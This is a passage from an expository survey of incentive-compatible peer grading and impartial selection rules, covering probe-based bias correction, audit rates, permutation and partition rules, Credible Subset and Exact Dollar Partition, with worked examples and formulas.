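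Olckers and Walsh note that the scheme works best when neighbours know each other's circumstances perfectly. Otherwise, honest mistakes can cause many disagreements. Suppose two honest students mark each essay as a pass or a fail, and each is right 90% of the time. They will disagree on 18% of the essays, so in a class of 200 the instructor has 36 disagreements to investigate even though nobody lied. With five graders per essay, at least one will disagree with the others about 41% of the time. Re-marking an essay shows which student was wrong but not why. If two students agree on the same false mark, the instructor has no disagreement to investigate, so the mark is never checked.

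### Hiding graded work in the pile

The organiser can grade some of the work in advance and mix it into every rater's pile, instead of waiting for disagreements. *Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading* (Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath, 2024) develops a method in which half of the papers each student grades are probes. The teaching staff have already graded these, and students cannot tell which ones they are.

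The probes show how harsh each student is. If $P_i$ is the set of probes that student i grades, $y_j$ the staff's grade for paper j and $\tilde y_j^{(i)}$ the student's, the estimated bias is

$$\hat b_i=\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j\in P_i}\bigl(\tilde y_j^{(i)}-y_j\bigr).$$

A student who gives 4.5 and 6.5 to probes that deserve 7 and 8 has an estimated bias of −2. If the same student gives another paper a 4, the method treats the 4 as a 6, so the student gains nothing by taking two points off everyone.

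The method also measures how much a student's errors vary around this bias. The final grade is a weighted average of the corrected grades and the usual class average, and students whose errors vary more get less weight. So if a student marks strong papers down and weak papers up, their average bias may be zero, but their errors will vary widely and the grades they give will count for less.

Students also earn a bonus that depends on how much their grades improve the accuracy of the result. Regrading requests give competitive students another reason to grade carefully. Students ask the staff to correct grades that are too low but not grades that are too high, so careless grading raises rivals' grades on average. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that students do best to grade as precisely as they can if precision takes no effort and they care at least as much about their own total as about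 everyone else's combined.

They tried the method in a programming course, where 42 students used it and 27 others used the median of the peer grades with no bonus. Students in the top quarter of each session earned 650 rupees, those in the next quarter 450, and so on down to 50. In both sessions, grades were accurate on average in the first two rounds, but in the third and last round students marked each other down by about 16% of the available points. They may have waited until nobody could retaliate, although each round also used different questions.

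The final grades in that round were wrong for four of the 27 quizzes graded by the median and one of the 42 graded by the new method. Chakraborty and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.03), but an exact test on such small counts gives about 0.07. There is better evidence that the correction for bias works: when they treated some quizzes from the median session as probes and corrected the students' grades, the average error fell from 14.8% of the points to zero. Students in the new method's session marked each other down as much as those in the median session, so the method evidently did not deter them but corrected the grades afterwards.

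This repair relies on students treating probes like other papers. The experiment offers only weak evidence that they did (p = 0.09), and students who compare the papers they were assigned could find the probes quite easily. In a class of 100 where each student grades four papers, two of them probes, ten probes would have 20 graders each, while the other papers would have about two. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest writing artificial papers with known mistakes, which gives the staff many probes with little effort. They also suggest including both good and bad probes, because a student who marks down only good papers would look unbiased on bad ones.

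With only two probes per student, the correction is also imprecise. If a student's honest errors have a standard deviation of one point, the estimate of their bias has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and subtracting that estimate adds the same error to every other grade they give.

### How often to audit

Suppose a misreport gains a rater g, an audit happens with probability p and exposes the misreport with probability d, and a rater whom it exposes loses the gain and pays a penalty F. Misreporting then earns $(1-pd)g-pdF$ on average, so honesty pays better if

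$$p>\frac{g}{d\,(g+F)}.$$

If the gain is two marks, the penalty ten and audits expose 80% of misreports, the organiser has to audit 21% of raters. If the penalty is only two marks, this rises to 63%.

The required audit rate rises if audits sometimes penalise honest mistakes. If an audit wrongly penalises an honest rater with probability $e$, the denominator becomes $dg+(d-e)F$. With $e$ at 20% and the ten-mark penalty, the organiser has to audit 26% of raters, and about 5% of honest raters wrongly lose ten marks. A harsher penalty would reduce the number of audits needed, but honest raters who were wrongly penalised would lose more marks.

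The organiser may also have to make it worthwhile to read the work at all. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, study students who can grade an essay at a cost c or guess. A student earns a reward R if a teaching assistant checks the essay and agrees with the student's grade. If most essays pass, the best guess is always "pass". Building on earlier work by Gao and others, they give the lowest checking rate that makes careful grading worthwhile, which in terms of passes and fails is

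$$x^*=\frac{c/R}{P_{ff}-P_{pf}}.$$

Here $P_{ff}$ is the probability that two careful readers would both fail an essay, and $P_{pf}$ is the probability that the first would pass it and the second would fail it. The difference $P_{ff} - P_{pf}$ is how much more often a careful student agrees with the assistant than a student who always writes "pass" does.

If 70% of essays deserve to pass, careful readers are right 90% of the time, and the reward is worth ten times the effort, then $P_{ff}$ is 0.25 and $P_{pf}$ is 0.09, so the assistant has to check 62.5% of the essays. If 90% of essays deserve to pass instead, both probabilities are 0.09. Someone who writes "pass" without reading is right as often as a careful reader, so no rate of checking is enough, however large the reward.

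Zarkoob and colleagues show that an organiser can save work by making the chance of a check depend on the grade that the student reports. In the example with 70% passes and one student per essay, checking about 25% of reported passes and 49% of reported fails is enough. The assistant then checks about a third of the essays instead of 62.5%. Because only checked students can earn the reward, the higher chance of a check makes reporting a fail more worthwhile. The method can also work with 90% passes if the reward is at least about 14 times the cost.

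An instructor can check several students by grading one essay, since each essay has several graders. De Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015), in *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, use this in a scheme that compares students with the instructor where possible and with each other otherwise. To keep students' typical errors below σ points, the chance of a comparison with the instructor has to exceed

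$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{\alpha\sigma^2}},$$

where C is the cost of reviewing in grade points and α is the weight of the reviewing grade. In their example α is 1/4, σ is one point, and five minutes of reviewing costs a student 1/16 of a point that they could have earned by improving their own homework. This gives a probability of one half. If each student in a class of 100 reviews five submissions, the instructor has to grade 13. In a class of 1,000 it would be about 130.

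The example counts only five minutes of work. If each of the five reviews takes five minutes, the formula gives a probability above one, so the reviewing grade would have to carry more weight. For very large classes, de Alfaro and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which the instructor checks a few students, who check others in turn. This keeps the instructor's workload fixed, but it depends on the students higher up being accurate.

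De Alfaro and colleagues also have data from CrowdGrader, their peer-grading tool. Before instructors could add their own grades, 24.3% of students gave the maximum to everything they reviewed, compared with 11.3% on assignments where instructors later used that option. Instructors chose whether to use it, so the assignments may have differed in other ways. The researchers conclude that collusion on undeserved top grades effectively stopped. But when instructors checked the remaining top grades, more than a quarter were too high by over 10%.

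## Choosing one winner without letting raters help themselves

With an impartial rule, the organiser doesn't have to check anyone's reports, but the candidate with the most support will sometimes lose. How much less support the winner can have depends mostly on whether the rule may use chance and whether the organiser may withhold the prize or award a second one.

### Rules that leave nothing to chance

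Holzman and Moulin consider groups in which everybody nominates exactly one other person. Besides impartiality, they ask for two modest properties: a person whom everyone else nominates should win, and a person whom nobody nominates should not. They prove that no deterministic rule that always names exactly one winner has all three properties.

We can see why with a group of four people, a, b, c and d. If such a rule exists, we can shuffle the four names at random before applying it, then undo the shuffle to identify the winner. The shuffled rule still has all three properties, and it gives people in equivalent positions equal chances of winning. In the table, b, c and d all nominate a at first, and then one person at a time switches their nomination.

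| Situation | Nominations | Chances of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a→b, b→a, c→a, d→a | a wins for certain, so b has no chance |
| b switches to c | a→b, b→c, c→a, d→a | b still has no chance, and nobody nominates d, so either a or c wins |
| Then a switches to c | a→c, b→c, c→a, d→a | a and c are in equivalent positions and nobody nominates b or d, so a has a chance of 1/2 |
| Instead of a, c switches to d | a→b, b→c, c→d, d→a | All four are in equivalent positions, so c has a chance of 1/4 |

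Under an impartial rule, people cannot change their own chances by switching. Since a has a chance of 1/2 after switching, a must have had 1/2 before, which leaves 1/2 for c. But c has a chance of 1/4 after switching, so c must have had 1/4 before. The chance c had before switching cannot be both 1/2 and 1/4, so no such rule exists.

In groups of four or more, an organiser who gives up one of the properties can keep the other two. Under Holzman and Moulin's "majority with default", the organiser names a default winner in advance and ignores that person's nomination. Anyone else who gets more than half of the remaining nominations wins. If nobody does, the default winner wins, possibly with no nominations. Alternatively, the organiser can pick one person in advance and give the prize to whoever that person nominates. The winner then has at least one nomination, but the person picked to nominate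 can never win, even if everyone else nominates them.

The theorem also limits the approximation ratio. In a group of 100, every deterministic impartial rule must sometimes elect somebody with no nominations, or pass over a person with 99 nominations for somebody with at most one. So no such rule can guarantee that the winner has more than 1/99 of the most-nominated person's support. Always electing whomever one fixed person nominates achieves this ratio.

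With secret ballots, a deterministic impartial rule that picks one winner ignores who cast which ballot, and any such rule must pick the same person whatever the ballots contain. Olckers and Walsh cite this result, which is also by Holzman and Moulin.

If raters may also abstain or nominate several people, a deterministic rule cannot guarantee that the winner has any share of the top support, however small. Alon and colleagues show this with two people, a and b, who nominate each other. Suppose the rule elects a. If b withdraws the nomination of a, b must still lose, even though b is now the only person with any support. They prove that the same holds for any fixed number of winners smaller than the whole group.

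### The limit for rules that use chance

A rule that uses chance can toss a coin between a and b. One of them, say b, wins with probability at most 1/2. If b withdraws its nomination of a, b's probability of winning cannot change, but b now has the only nomination. The winner's expected support is therefore at most half of the top support. Fischer and Klimm use this argument to show that no impartial rule can guarantee more than half of the top support.

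The argument relies on an odd case in which only one person nominates anybody. In a real contest the favourite usually has more than one nomination, and then some rules do better than 1/2.

Impartiality only protects against raters who act alone. Alon and colleagues show that a rule can guarantee very little if it must also prevent every coalition from raising the chances of all its members. When nobody nominates anyone, at least two of the n people have a chance of at most 1/(n − 1). If these two nominate each other, at least one of them must not gain. That person can then withdraw their own nomination without changing their chance, which leaves them as the only person nominated. So the rule cannot guarantee the only person nominated more than a 1/(n − 1) chance of winning, which is barely better than a random draw.

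### Splitting the group at random

The simplest useful rule is a random partition. The organiser tosses a coin for each person to decide whether they will vote or be eligible for the prize. The eligible person with the most nominations from voters wins.

This guarantees a quarter of the top support. Suppose the favourite has Δ nominations. The favourite is eligible with probability 1/2, and in that case each person who nominated them is a voter with probability 1/2. On average, Δ/2 of the favourite's nominations then count, and whoever wins has at least as many. The expected support of the winner is therefore at least

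$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\Delta}{2}=\frac{\Delta}{4}.$$

If there is only one nomination in the whole group, the rule does no better than this (apart from lucky draws among people with no counted nominations). The guarantee improves as the favourite's support grows. Fischer and Klimm show that for an even number Δ it is

$$\frac12-\frac{1}{2^{\Delta+2}}\binom{\Delta}{\Delta/2},$$

which comes to 0.375 for two nominations, 0.44 for ten and 0.48 for a hundred. It can never pass 1/2, because half of the time the favourite is a voter and the other candidates may have hardly any support.

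Fischer and Klimm also divide people into k groups at random and take the groups in order, so that earlier groups judge the people in later ones. This guarantees (k − 1)/(2k) of the top support, which rises from 1/3 with three groups to 0.45 with ten.

### Taking people one at a time

If every person forms a group of their own, the result is the permutation rule, which reaches the limit of 1/2. It works as follows:

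1. Put everyone in random order. The first person is the leader, with a total of zero.
2. Take the next person and count the nominations they have from people earlier in the order, leaving out the leader's.
3. If this count is at least as high as the leader's total, the newcomer becomes the leader. The old leader is out of the running, so a nomination from them now counts towards the newcomer's total.
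4. Go on to the end of the order. The last leader wins.

The organiser uses a person's nominations only once that person can no longer win, which makes the rule impartial.

Fischer and Klimm's proof that this rule guarantees 1/2 is intricate, but *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (Bousquet, Norin and Vetta, 2014) gives a much shorter one. Suppose that j of the favourite's Δ nominators come before the favourite. At most one of them can be the leader when the favourite's turn comes, so at least j − 1 of their nominations count. If the favourite takes the lead, any nomination from the old leader counts too, and the favourite's total is j. If not, the leader's total is higher than the favourite's count, so it is at least j. The leader's total never falls, so the winner has at least j nominations. In a random order, j is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to Δ, so the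 winner has at least Δ/2 nominations on average.

The permutation rule offers little privacy because the organiser has to know who nominated whom and process the ballots one by one. Fischer and Klimm note that a rule with a few large groups can process each group's ballots together, which partly hides individual opinions. They leave open whether any rule can match the permutation rule's guarantee with more anonymity.

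### A worked example

Suppose A nominates B, while B and C both nominate A. A then has two nominations, B has one and C has none. The table shows what the permutation rule does in each of the six possible orders.

| Order | What happens | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B replaces A and stays ahead of C | B |
| A, C, B | C replaces A, then B takes the lead with A's nomination | B |
| B, A, C | A replaces B and stays ahead of C | A |
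| B, C, A | C replaces B, then A takes the lead with B's nomination | A |
| C, A, B | A replaces C and stays ahead of B | A |
| C, B, A | B replaces C, then A takes the lead with C's nomination | A |

A wins four times out of six and B twice, so the winner has (4 × 2 + 2 × 1)/6 = 1.67 nominations on average, out of a possible two.

The order C, A, B shows why the leader's own nomination can't be counted right away. When B's turn comes, A leads with one nomination, from C. If A's nomination of B counted, B would tie with A and take the lead, and A could prevent this by nominating C instead.

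B has a 1/3 chance of winning and cannot change it. If B nominates C instead of A, B still wins only in the orders A, B, C and A, C, B. The switch affects only A and C, who now win in two orders each. If the organiser simply counted nominations, B would certainly lose by nominating A, but nominating C would create a three-way tie and give B a 1/3 chance in a random draw.

The random partition does worse here. There are eight equally likely ways to divide three people into voters and eligible people. A wins in three of them, B in two and C in one. C wins with no nominations when C is the only eligible person. In the other two, one side is empty. If the organiser awards nothing in those cases, the winner's expected support is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/8 = 1.0. Fischer and Klimm's version instead draws a winner at random, which raises the figure to 1.25.

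### Exactly one nomination each

Requiring everyone to nominate somebody rules out the worst situations. Fischer and Klimm show that the permutation rule then guarantees at least 7/12 of the top support, and that no impartial rule can guarantee more than 3/4. If everyone has to nominate exactly one person, the permutation rule guarantees 2/3. Cembrano and colleagues prove this and give the exact guarantee when the favourite has an even number Δ of nominations:

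$$\frac{3\Delta+2}{4\Delta+4}.$$

The guarantee is 2/3 for two nominations and 0.73 for ten. An odd number has the same guarantee as the even number just below it, except that the guarantee for one nomination is 1, because then everybody has exactly one.

The guarantee is lowest when the favourite has two nominations and very many others have one each. At least one of those others will almost certainly come after their only nominator and have a total of one. The favourite is sure to beat that total only if both of their nominators come earlier, which happens a third of the time. The winner therefore has two nominations a third of the time and one otherwise. The average is 4/3, which is two-thirds of the maximum of two.

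Cembrano and colleagues also found a slightly better rule. For groups of six or more, it is a lottery between the permutation rule and one adapted from a method for sharing prizes with runners-up. It guarantees 2105/3147 of the top support, or about 0.669. The improvement over 0.667 is too small to matter in practice, but it proves that the permutation rule is not the best possible here. The best guarantee lies somewhere between 0.669 and 76/105, or about 0.724, but its exact value is unknown.

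A much simpler option is to draw one ballot at random and elect the person it names. In the worked example this gives A a chance of 2/3 and B a chance of 1/3, as the permutation rule does. According to Olckers and Walsh, Mackenzie proved in 2015 that drawing a ballot is the only impartial rule that works with anonymous ballots and never elects a person without nominations. But it does badly when support is scattered. Suppose that in a group of 100 the favourite has ten nominations and 90 others have one each. The winner then has 1.9 nominations on average, whereas the permutation rule guarantees an average of at least 7.3.

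### Withholding the prize or awarding two

So far the organiser has had to name exactly one winner, but some organisers have more freedom. A society can skip its medal for a year, for example.

If everyone nominates one person, the organiser can give the prize to whoever receives more than half of the nominations, and to nobody if no one does. This rule is impartial and is similar to the two-thirds requirement in papal elections. It always elects a unanimous favourite and never elects a person without nominations. It needs no randomness and works with anonymous ballots. But again, there is often no winner. In a group of 100, a candidate with 50 nominations gets nothing even if no rival has more than five.

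Another solution is to allow more than one prize. *Impartial nomination correspondences* (Tamura and Ohseto, 2014) describes a rule called plurality with runners-up, which gives a prize to everyone who has the most nominations. If a single leader is ahead by only one nomination, each runner-up who nominated the leader also wins. Such a runner-up could have forced a tie and won by nominating someone else, but has no reason to do so because they win either way.

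In the worked example, A leads B by one nomination and B nominated A, so both win. If B had nominated C, all three would have tied and B would still have won. Tamura and Ohseto show that, for groups of at least four people, the rule has all three properties that Holzman and Moulin found incompatible when a rule must choose a single winner.

The organiser cannot know in advance how many prizes this will take. In an example from Olckers and Walsh, the nominations of five people form a ring, so each has one and all five win. If one person switches their nomination, someone else has two, and only that person and the one who switched win. A single rater can therefore take the prize from three others, although without gaining anything. Tamura and Ohseto also have a version with at most two winners, but it breaks ties by an order fixed in advance, which favours people near the top of the list.

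An organiser with enough money can keep the ordinary count. Alon and colleagues point out that raters have no reason to lie if the organiser pays every loser the value of the prize. In a group of 100, that means paying out the value of 99 extra prizes.

### When the favourite has many nominations

The limits of 1/2 and 3/4 come from cases where the favourite has only one or two nominations. Bousquet and colleagues show that once the favourite has enough nominations, the permutation rule guarantees nearly 3/4 of the favourite's support, even if raters can abstain or nominate any number of people.

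To see where 3/4 comes from, imagine running the rule without the favourite, and suppose the winner's total is a share c of the favourite's support. Now insert the favourite at a random place in the order. With many nominators spread evenly through the order, the favourite wins if placed after roughly the first share c of it, which happens with probability 1 − c. Otherwise the winner still has at least the share c. On average, the winner has at least

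$$(1-c)\cdot 1+c\cdot c=1-c+c^2$$

of the top support. This is smallest at c = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The permutation rule really can do this badly, however many nominations the favourite has, if there is a large crowd of candidates with about half as many.

The permutation rule undercounts the favourite's support because, on average, half of the favourite's nominators come later in the order. Bousquet and colleagues avoid this with a "slicing" rule that puts the likely winners near the end. It first draws a small random sample of people, who can no longer win, and uses their nominations to estimate everyone else's support. It then sorts the others into slices by estimated support and goes through them from lowest to highest. At each stage, the leader is whoever has the most nominations from people already out of the running. By the time the rule reaches the strongest candidates, it has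 counted nearly everyone's nominations.

The slicing rule can guarantee any share of the top support below 100%, provided the favourite has enough nominations. With the constants in the proof, a guarantee of 90% requires about four billion billion nominations, whatever the size of the group. Bousquet and colleagues say they did not try to reduce this number, and the rule may well do better in practice than the proof can show. Still, the organiser of a real prize can conclude from the theorem only that no fixed limit such as 3/4 applies to large elections.

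### Guarantees in nominations instead of shares

*Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees* (Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas, 2019) measures the difference, rather than the ratio, between the number of nominations the most-nominated person receives and the number the winner receives. For groups in which everyone nominates one person, it proposes a rule that first draws k names at random, allowing repeats, to form a sample. Anyone outside the sample who is nominated by someone in it is a finalist. The finalist with the most nominations from non-finalists wins. If there are no finalists, nobody wins.

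The rule is impartial because people cannot make themselves finalists, and the nominations of finalists don't count. There can be at most k finalists, so the favourite loses at most k nominations by this restriction. A larger sample costs the favourite more nominations but makes it less likely that the favourite misses the final. Caragiannis and colleagues show that in a group of n people the expected gap is at most

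$$2(k-1)+\frac{n+1}{k+1},$$

which is of the order of √n if k is too.

Cembrano, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion*, achieve a similar gap without randomness by dealing with the votes that front-runners cast for each other. Their example is the 2021 award for FIFA's best male player, which Robert Lewandowski won with 48 votes to Lionel Messi's 44. Both could vote as captains of their national teams. Lewandowski voted for Messi, but Messi did not vote for Lewandowski.

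The rule has two thresholds. It goes through the people whose totals reach the lower threshold, from the highest total down, and deletes the nominations they made. Each deletion can push somebody else below the lower threshold, so the rule updates the totals as it goes. At the end, the person with the most remaining nominations wins if they reach the higher threshold, and otherwise nobody wins. For well-chosen thresholds, people who could win have no influence on which nominations the rule deletes, and the gap is at most √(8n).

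The table shows the largest possible gap for three rules when everyone nominates one person. For the random sample rule, the gap is an average over the draws, with the best choice of k.

| Rule | Uses chance? | Group of 100 | Group of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority with default | No | 50 | 5,000 |
| Two thresholds | No | 28 | 282 |
| Random sample | Yes | about 25 | about 279 |

These guarantees are weak for a small group. If the favourite has 20 nominations out of 100, a guaranteed gap of at most 25 allows any winner, or none. The permutation rule loses at most about a quarter of the favourite's nominations, so in a group of 100 the random sample has a better guarantee only if almost everyone nominates the favourite. In a group of 10,000, the random sample's guarantee is better once the favourite has more than about 1,100 nominations.

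If people may instead nominate as many others as they like, Caragiannis and colleagues use the random sample as a jury, whose members pick the winner from everyone else, and the gap is of the order of $n^{2/3}(\ln n)^{1/3}$. Cembrano and colleagues prove that in this setting every deterministic impartial rule will, in some cases, elect nobody or someone with no nominations, even though one person has been nominated by everyone else.

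### Using a forecast of the winner

An organiser often has some idea of who will win before counting the nominations. *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, published in October 2025, examines how much this forecast can help. It rates a rule by its consistency, the share of the top support guaranteed when the forecast is right, and its robustness, the share guaranteed whatever the forecast. Always electing the predicted person has a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 0. The ordinary permutation rule does not use the forecast and has 1/2 for both.

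If people may nominate any number of others, the two numbers cannot add up to more than 1. The example of two people who nominate each other shows this. Suppose the forecast names one of them, a.

- If a withdraws the nomination of b, a has the only nomination and the forecast is right, so a's chance must be at least the consistency.
- If b withdraws instead, b has the only nomination and the forecast is wrong, so b's chance must be at least the robustness.

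When two raters nominate each other, neither can change their own chance of winning by withdrawing their nomination, so each must already have the chance they would have after withdrawing. Since only one of them can win, these two chances add up to at most 1.

A modified permutation rule reaches this limit. The predicted person gets a fixed number ρ between 1/2 and 1, and everyone else draws a random number between 0 and 1. The organiser then takes people from the lowest number to the highest. With ρ = 0.8, each of the predicted person's nominators has an 80% chance of coming earlier, so the consistency is 0.8. The robustness is 1 − ρ, or 0.2.

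This low robustness applies when the favourite's only nomination comes from the predicted person, who probably comes too late in the order for it to count. Other nominators still come before the favourite half of the time. If the favourite has ten nominations, including one from the predicted person that counts with probability 0.2, the rule counts (9 × 0.5 + 0.2)/10 = 47% of them on average. So a wrong forecast does little damage once the favourite has a fair number of nominations.

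A lottery that sometimes selects the predicted person and otherwise uses the ordinary permutation rule can have the same consistency and robustness as the modified permutation rule. But to reach a consistency of 0.8 and a robustness of 0.2, the lottery has to ignore the nominations 60% of the time, even if everyone else nominates a person whom the forecast missed. In a group of 100, the modified permutation rule would select that person about 98% of the time.

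Using a forecast reduces robustness even less if everyone nominates exactly one person. The organiser can then put the predicted person last, so that all of that person's nominations count. This gives a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 1/2, compared with 2/3 for both under the ordinary permutation rule. The loss of robustness shrinks as the favourite's support grows. When the favourite has ten nominations, the guarantee is 0.70 even if the forecast is wrong, compared with 0.73 without a forecast.

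In the worked example, a correct forecast puts A last, and A always wins. If the forecast wrongly puts C last, the order is either A, B, C, in which case B wins, or B, A, C, in which case A wins. The winner then has 1.5 nominations on average, slightly fewer than the 1.67 without a forecast.

The paper suggests taking the forecast from experts or from a language model that is not a candidate, since the rule could be used for AI systems that vote on each other. The proof of impartiality treats the forecast as fixed. If the organiser bases the forecast on a straw poll of the candidates, each candidate can influence their own chances through the poll, and the rule is no longer impartial.

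## Choosing several winners or ranking everyone

With one prize, an impartial rule can guarantee no more than half of the favourite's support. The limit is much looser with several prizes, because a single rater then has less influence on the result as a whole. Suppose there are k prizes and k + 1 people in a ring, each of whom nominates the next. At least one of them wins with probability k/(k + 1) or less. If that person withdraws their nomination, their chance cannot change, but now only k people have a nomination and an ideal rule would select them all. The impartial rule leaves this person out with probability at least 1/(k + 1), which costs it at least

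$$\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$$

of the top support. That is one half for a single prize but only 1/420 for 20 prizes. The argument comes from Alon and colleagues. Later work has found a stricter limit, about 95% for 20 prizes, but it too approaches 100% as the number of prizes grows.

Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2016) show in *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* that an impartial single-winner rule stops being impartial if an organiser runs it several times and removes each winner. A rater who hopes for the second prize is better off if the strongest rival has already taken the first, and so has a reason to help that rival in the first round.

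### When the best candidates share a group

The partition rule extends easily to several prizes. The organiser splits people into groups at random and gives each group the same number of prizes, which go to the members with the most support from other groups. But with two prizes and two groups, the two best candidates end up in the same group about half the time. One of them then loses, even if everybody agrees that they are the best two.

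The problem remains when there are more prizes. Suppose 100 people compete for 20 places and are split into four groups of 25, with five places per group. One group may contain eight of the best 20 candidates and another only three. On average, 2.7 of the best 20 miss out, even if every report is accurate.

Fewer groups would reduce this loss, but the organiser would ignore more nominations, because those within a group don't count. With g groups, about 1/g of the nominations go unused. Each group has k/g places and typically contains about √(k/g) too many or too few of the best k candidates, which is a share √(g/k) of its places. The two losses are equal when g is the cube root of k. This is roughly why Alon and colleagues could prove a guarantee that approaches 1, with a shortfall of order 1/∛k. For 1,000 prizes, the best number of groups is ten, and each loss is about a tenth. For 20 prizes,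 the best number is about three, and the losses are much larger.

Bjelde, Fischer and Klimm went to the other extreme and used one group per prize. Their rule recovers some nominations within each group by putting its members in random order, as in the permutation rule. Cembrano, Griesbach and Stahlberg (2023), in *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights*, give its guarantee as

$$\frac{k}{k+1}\left(1-\Bigl(\frac{k-1}{k}\Bigr)^{k+1}\right),$$

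which is 0.58 for two prizes and 0.63 for 20, and barely rises after that. With 20 groups, about 36% of them contain none of the best 20 candidates, and their prizes go to somebody weaker. A forecast can help here. The version in *Impartial Selection with Predictions* puts exactly one predicted winner in each group. For a large number of prizes, this guarantees nearly all of the top support if the forecast is right, and still about 0.63 if it is wrong.

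### Leaving a place empty

An impartial rule that uses no randomness and must fill every place can't guarantee the quality of the winners. Bjelde and colleagues found a rule that can, if the organiser is allowed to leave a place empty. As Olckers and Walsh describe it, the organiser puts people in order and runs the permutation rule once forwards and once backwards. The winner of each run gets a prize, and if the same person wins both, the second prize goes unused.

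Suppose the most-nominated person has Δ nominations, j of them from people earlier in the order. The forward winner then has at least j nominations from people before them, and the backward winner has at least Δ − j from people after them. Together they have at least Δ, even if they are the same person. The two most-nominated people have at most 2Δ between them, so the rule guarantees at least half of their total without any randomness. It never selects more than two people, so with k prizes the guarantee falls to 1/k of the top k people's total.

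Cembrano, Griesbach and Stahlberg improve on this for larger numbers of prizes, and their rule also accepts weighted nominations, such as scores. Everyone competes in two groups and never meets the same rival in both, so a nomination that the rule ignores in one group counts in the other. With 100 people and up to 50 prizes, it guarantees 1/4 of the top support, compared with 1/50 for the forward-and-backward rule.

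A conference may have a separate limit for each track, and a telescope has a fixed number of hours that large and small proposals must share. Cembrano, Klimm and Merino (2024), in *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints*, prove that randomly splitting people into voters and candidates still guarantees a quarter of the best possible total score under any such limit, as long as removing a winner never breaks the limit. If each person scores only one other, the guarantee can rise to a third with a fixed number of hours and to a half with limits per track.

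### Credible Subset

These guarantees assume that people can nominate anyone, but a reviewer of grant proposals can read only a few. In 2013 the US National Science Foundation announced a pilot in which applicants would each rank seven of the other proposals. It combined the rankings with a Borda count, which is not impartial. Kurokawa, Lev and colleagues, in *Impartial Peer Review*, responded with a rule called Credible Subset. With k prizes and m reviews per person, it works as follows:

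1. Find the k people with the highest total scores.
2. Add anyone else who would have been in the top k if they had given zero to everyone they reviewed. The people on this longer list are the credible candidates. Suppose there are c of them.
3. With probability c/(k + m), draw k winners at random from the list. Otherwise, nobody wins.

Raters can pull down only the m people they review, so there are never more than k + m credible candidates. Each of them wins with probability

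$$\frac{c}{k+m}\cdot\frac{k}{c}=\frac{k}{k+m}.$$

The number c cancels out. A rater may be able to remove a rival from the list, but the probability that nobody wins then rises just enough to offset the gain.

With 20 prizes and five reviews per person, every credible candidate has an 80% chance of winning. The probability that nobody wins is 1 − c/25, where c is the number of credible candidates. That is 20% if only the top 20 are credible, 12% if two others are as well, and zero if five others are.

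The winners' expected support is at least k/(k + m), here 80%, of what an ordinary count would achieve with the same number of honest reviews. Kurokawa and colleagues prove that when the number of prizes is the square of the number of reviews per person, no impartial rule can do noticeably better in a very large group. The guarantee is much better when prizes far outnumber reviews per person. An artificial intelligence conference in 2013 accepted 413 papers and gave each reviewer fewer than ten, which would put the guarantee above 97%.

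A funding agency could hardly accept a one-in-five risk of giving out no grants. Assigning more reviews per person increases this risk, although it would normally improve the decision. With 30 prizes, going from five reviews each to 15 raises the maximum risk from 14% to 33%. When Aziz and colleagues simulated several rules on data modelled on the pilot, Credible Subset did about as well as an ordinary count whenever it selected anyone, but its average was poor because it often selected nobody.

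The organiser can avoid the empty rounds because, as Kurokawa and colleagues note, the guarantee depends only on each person's chance of winning, not on whether everyone wins or loses together. With 20 credible candidates, the organiser can draw 16 winners every time. With 22, it would be 17 or 18. Some prizes still go unused, but never all of them. An outstanding proposal still has the same 80% chance as one at the bottom of the list.

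### Exact Dollar Partition

Aziz and colleagues keep the groups of the partition rule but let outsiders decide how many places each group deserves. They borrow the idea from the division of a dollar among partners. Their rule, Exact Dollar Partition, has five steps:

1. Split everyone at random into groups of equal or nearly equal size.
2. Have each person score m people from other groups, and rescale the scores so that each rater gives out exactly one point in total.
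3. Add up the points that each group receives. A group with a tenth of all the points gets a quota of a tenth of the places.
4. If the quotas are not whole numbers, use a lottery to round each one up or down, so that the total is exactly k and every group gets its quota on average.
5. In each group, give the places to the members with the most points.

Raters cannot change their own group's quota, because each rater always divides exactly one point among people in other groups. They also cannot affect who wins within their own group.

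The lottery is necessary because, under a fixed rounding rule, impartiality requires that a group with a quota of 1.5 always gets the same number of places. Two groups with quotas of 1.5 should get three places between them, but they would get four if the rule rounds up and two if it rounds down. The organiser also needs at least three groups. With two groups of equal size, each gives all its points to the other, so the quotas are always equal and the rule is the same as the ordinary partition.

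Aziz and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an example in which 18 people, divided into three groups of six, compete for six places. Everybody agrees that four of the best six are in the first group and two are in the second. The partition rule gives each group two places, so it leaves out two of the best six and selects two people from the third group whom nobody supports. Exact Dollar Partition sets quotas of four, two and zero, so the best six win.

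Unlike Credible Subset, this rule has no proven approximation ratio. When an outstanding candidate is grouped with the weakest ones, that candidate's points raise the group's quota, and a weak candidate may be selected too. Rescaling also discards information, because a rater who reviews excellent proposals gives out one point in total, the same as a rater who reviews poor ones.

In simulations with 130 people, Exact Dollar Partition selected on average between 0.5% and 5% more of the top candidates than equal quotas did, and its results varied less. When the groups were lopsided, the improvement was as much as 25%. In the setting closest to the pilot, with 30 places, it selected about one more undeserving candidate than an ordinary count did. All the simulated raters were honest, so the simulations show how much accuracy is lost by using an impartial method when nobody would have cheated.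 An ordinary count would do worse if some raters cheated.

### PeerNomination

Groups are unnecessary if the number of winners can vary. In *PEERNOMINATION*, Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov (2020) propose judging each candidate separately. If there are k places for n people and each person reviews m others, the m works a person reviews will typically include about km/n that deserve a place. Each reviewer's top km/n works therefore count as nominated, and a candidate wins if at least half of their reviewers nominate them.

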